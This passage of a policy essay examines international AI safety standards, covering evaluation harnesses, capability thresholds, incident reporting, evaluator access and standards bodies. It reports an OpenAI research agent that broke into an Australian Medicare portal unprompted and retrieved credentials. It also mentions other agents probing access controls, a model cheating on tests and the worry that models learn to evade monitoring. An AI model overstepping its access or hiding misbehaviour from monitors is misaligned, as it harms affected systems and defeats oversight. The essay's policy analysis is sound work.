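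Developers have an interest in which harness testers use. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that the official harness understated GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities. The argument had some merit, since OpenAI's own harness let the model solve all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. But if a high score triggered a restriction, a developer would have reason to prefer a harness that produced a lower score. A safety standard should therefore require testing with the strongest set-up that the developer or its customers could realistically use, alongside a common set-up for comparisons.

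### Setting capability thresholds

A threshold needs a defined ability, a test, a level, a rule for uncertain results, and a duty that applies once the threshold is crossed. Companies have their own thresholds, such as OpenAI's High and Critical. But *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) found limited agreement even on what a company's safety framework is, and urged the network to work on that. The network's July 2026 guidance explains how to run a test but leaves the interpretation of results to others.

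METR had to make such an interpretation without a reliable figure when it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied mainly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. This was reasonable, but another expert could weigh the same evidence differently. Such a disagreement matters little in an advisory report, but much more if the verdict stops a company from releasing a product.

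Governments could make this easier by setting two thresholds. If any sensible scoring method put a model above the lower threshold, its developer would have to allow more tests. Only a clearer result above the higher threshold would lead to a restriction. Under this system, GPT-5.6 Sol would have gone back for better testing instead of passing or failing based on how METR chose to score cheating.

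Tests also become less useful over time. Once models score 99.9%, a test can barely distinguish a more capable model from its predecessor, and a model may have seen the questions in training. The US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), started a programme in July that keeps test data away from developers. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* says the programme begins with models that handle images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. An international threshold for hacking or loss of control would need similarly protected tests and a way to replace them without accidentally raising or lowering the limit, for instance by running the old and new tests on the same models.

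### Classifying and reporting incidents

In June 2026 an OpenAI model was researching how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. It was an experimental model for internal use, without the full safeguards of OpenAI's products. It found a way to run commands on a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The documents in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* show how slowly the news travelled (dates are Australian):

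- **19 June:** the agent gets into the portal.
- **12 August:** by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after going back over billions of runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September:** staff see the email almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** the agency confirms the flaw, rates the incident "low" in impact and takes the portal offline.
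- **19 September:** the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it.

The notice was also incomplete, or at least out of date within weeks. OpenAI wrote on 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. By the end of the month it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI still says the model reached no patient records. Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, said a report should be prompt, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's met none of these requirements, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, a Russian-language article based on Australian reporting.

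A standard notice could have fixed much of this. The deadlines below are illustrative:

| What the developer must send | Deadline | What it would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| First alert: which system, when, how, and whether access continues | 24 hours after discovering a likely breach | Services Australia would have heard by 13 August, four weeks earlier |
| The same alert to a national contact, with a phone call if nobody confirms receipt | 12 hours after the alert | The AI Safety Institute would have known within a day instead of nine, and the email would not have sat unread |
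| What the agent read, wrote or took, and which other sites it tried | 72 hours after the alert | Other agencies could have checked their records in August |
| The model's task, its status and any missing safeguards | 72 hours after the alert | Officials would have seen that ordinary research had led to a break-in |
| Corrections | 24 hours after learning of an error | The change about credentials would have reached the agency directly |
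| A public summary | 14 days after the alert, with a short extension if publication would help attackers | Australians would have known by 27 August, not 24 September |

These deadlines begin when the company discovers a breach, so they do not cover the 54 days before 12 August. To detect breaches sooner, developers need to monitor their agents' contact with outside systems. If OpenAI had found this breach within three days, the alert would have been due by 23 June. The Australian government shares some of the blame. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese ordered an investigation that would also examine why government systems had missed the intrusion.

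The "low" rating shows why incident reports should rate harm and loss of control separately. As far as anyone knew, little harm had come to patients, so the agency's judgement made sense for an ordinary cyberattack. But a model had broken into a government server without anyone telling it to, and AI safety researchers had good reason to want to know that quickly.

OpenAI's other Australian cases are a good test of where reporting should begin. At Victoria's health department, agents used an exposed access key to get survey statistics, and it isn't clear whether outsiders should have been able to. At the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, a model obtained internal logs using credentials that a public tool supplied. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents downloaded data that seems to have been public and tried unsuccessfully to get past access controls. The first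 two cases probably deserve a notice. The failed attempts could go into a monthly summary, because officials who get too many urgent alerts might miss a serious one.

Experts also disagree about the right trigger for contact between governments. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that an agent's unauthorised access to a website would be a likely reason to use the US-China channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic damage, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would meet Triolo's standard but not Chan's.

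Existing rules leave similar gaps. California requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a life is in imminent danger. But the law mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it might well not apply to a case like this, and a report to California would not automatically reach the Australian government. The OECD's common reporting framework is voluntary. According to The Insider, Australian officials thought it unlikely that OpenAI had broken Australian law. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help develop practical methods for disclosing such incidents.

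The victim of a breach may also want to keep it quiet. Before the breach became public, the Services Australia official handling it wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. A government embarrassed by its own security could use such an agreement to delay the news for months, so the public summary needs a deadline that the company and the agency can't agree to waive.

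### Giving evaluators secure access

An access standard has to specify which version of a model outsiders can test, which internal records they can read, how they must protect those records and what they may publish. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI also told METR about some internal incidents.

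In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says the review concerned secrets and did not lead METR to change any conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns the public not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

The rules Anthropic later agreed with METR are better in this respect because they limit redactions to categories set in advance. A standard could make that the minimum and require the evaluator to mark each redaction and give the reason, so that foreign governments would at least know what kind of information had been withheld.

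Publication rules can't remove the limits of testing a model before release. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse behaviour. If a later model seems better behaved, it may only have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks evaluators can't rule this out without deep access to a company's internal systems, so an access standard has to cover training and monitoring records as well as the finished model.

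Evaluators must also keep some information secret. Canada's AI safety institute argues for as much openness as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, but would withhold details that could help someone build a weapon, bypass a model's safeguards or train a model on the test. Withholding those details also limits what could go into the public repository of results planned in the Paris Call. Evaluators still lack a common set of security requirements, which would stop a lab from rejecting an unwelcome evaluator by calling it insecure.

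### Who writes the standards

| Body | Who belongs | How it decides | Work on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), through a joint committee | National standards bodies, one per country | One vote each. A draft needs two-thirds of the participating members' votes, with no more than a quarter of all votes against | Common terms, risk management, and ISO/IEC 42001 on how an organisation manages AI |
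| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Governments, with companies and universities as additional members | Usually consensus, with formal votes for governments | A standard for benchmarking models, and groups on robots and the identity of AI agents |
| CEN and CENELEC, the main European bodies for AI | European national standards bodies | Consensus, then votes that take population into account | Standards that support the EU's AI Act |
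| NIST | A US agency, advised by a consortium of about 280 organisations | NIST publishes drafts for comment and makes the final decision | Testing guidelines, protected tests, and drafts for other bodies |
| NAAIMES | Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States | Agreement among the institutes, which binds nobody | Guidance on evaluations, with agents next |

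A company can follow ISO/IEC 42001 and still build a dangerous model, because the standard covers responsibilities and procedures but sets no limit on the model's capabilities. The ITU's benchmarking standard, F.748.44, which Stokel-Walker dates to March 2025, is closer to a test of the model itself. The ITU's work on identifying agents could also help with incidents, because a hospital that finds an intruding agent in its systems needs to know whose it is.

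The European standards bodies have the most direct route into law. When the Commission accepts one of their standards under the AI Act, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching legal duty. This saves the company trouble and gives the people who wrote the standard considerable influence over what the law requires in practice.

NAAIMES has the most relevant expertise of the five. Its members have tested models together, and Japan's AI Safety Institute lists joint exercises on testing models in different languages and on testing agents. But China isn't a member, and Kenya is the only African country that is. The network is also not fully detached from national politics. NIST (2026) said that the American institute would "advocate for U.S. interests" there, as well as for good measurement.

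Large companies can dominate standards work even where they have no vote, because they can pay several engineers to write the first draft, attend the calls and answer the comments. Full membership of the ITU's standards arm costs a large company 31,800 Swiss francs a year, though some members pay less. Google can easily afford that, but it is a real expense for a small nonprofit. A ministry in a poor country may have one vote at ISO but nobody free to read the draft, and others have usually settled the main choices by the time it votes.

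The American system gives companies another opening to influence standards. NIST plans to develop "zero drafts" with its consortium and pass them to standards bodies led by the private sector. The consortium includes Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, as well as state and local governments and nonprofits, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). But FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that NIST hasn't published records of the consortium's meetings or achievements, so outsiders can't tell what each member contributed.

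Excluding companies would make the standards worse. OpenAI had a self-interested reason to complain about ARC Prize's harness, but its complaint identified a real limitation. Standards bodies could instead publish who wrote and changed each draft, limit how many drafters share an employer, and pay independent experts and people from poorer countries for their time. Paying them would probably help most, because some people who are allowed to attend can't afford to.

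### Whether standards can come before the politics

| Standard | Inclusive approach | Coalition of middle powers | Great-power approach | Self-governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting compute | Useful for tracking who can build what | Needed where a law uses a compute limit | Essential for a limit on training | Rarely needed |
| Running evaluations | Essential, so that states without labs can compare models | Essential for control of market access | Needed if the deal covers abilities | Essential for comparing labs |
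| Capability thresholds | Needed once an international body can act on them | Needed for orders and fines | Essential for limits on dangerous abilities | Each lab can set its own, but a joint pause needs a common one |
| Reporting incidents | Essential, with every state able to receive notices | Essential | Essential for the warning channel | Needed for warnings between labs |
| Secure access | Needed for international inspectors | Essential for the members' institutes | Hardest, since the evaluator may work for a rival | Essential for outside evaluators |

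Every approach needs incident reports and evaluations, so work on these would be useful whoever ends up in charge. Bilel Jamoussi, the deputy director of the ITU's standardisation bureau, thinks international standards are the most practical place to start cooperating on AI. The network's record partly supports him. The Trump administration removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute, and the network has dropped the word too, but American officials kept working with the other members on evaluations and helped produce the guidance of July 2026.

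They agreed on a fairly narrow subject, though, and even that took 20 months from the network's launch. The guidance does not extend to deciding whether a model is too dangerous. Philippe Metzger, who runs the IEC, says consensus has become much harder to reach in a more fragmented world. Even if the Paris Call leads to common evaluations, its signatories would still have to decide which results require action.

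Engineers can agree on how to count operations, record a test or fill in a notice while their governments are still arguing. They can't settle where to set a threshold, because that depends on how much risk people will accept and who bears it. The same is true of the burden of proof and a rival's right to enter a lab. Governments should therefore leave those choices open in the technical texts and make them in public. Otherwise a committee could decide that detected cheating counts as failure, and a model like GPT-5.6 Sol would meet a 24-hour limit without any minister approving the risk.
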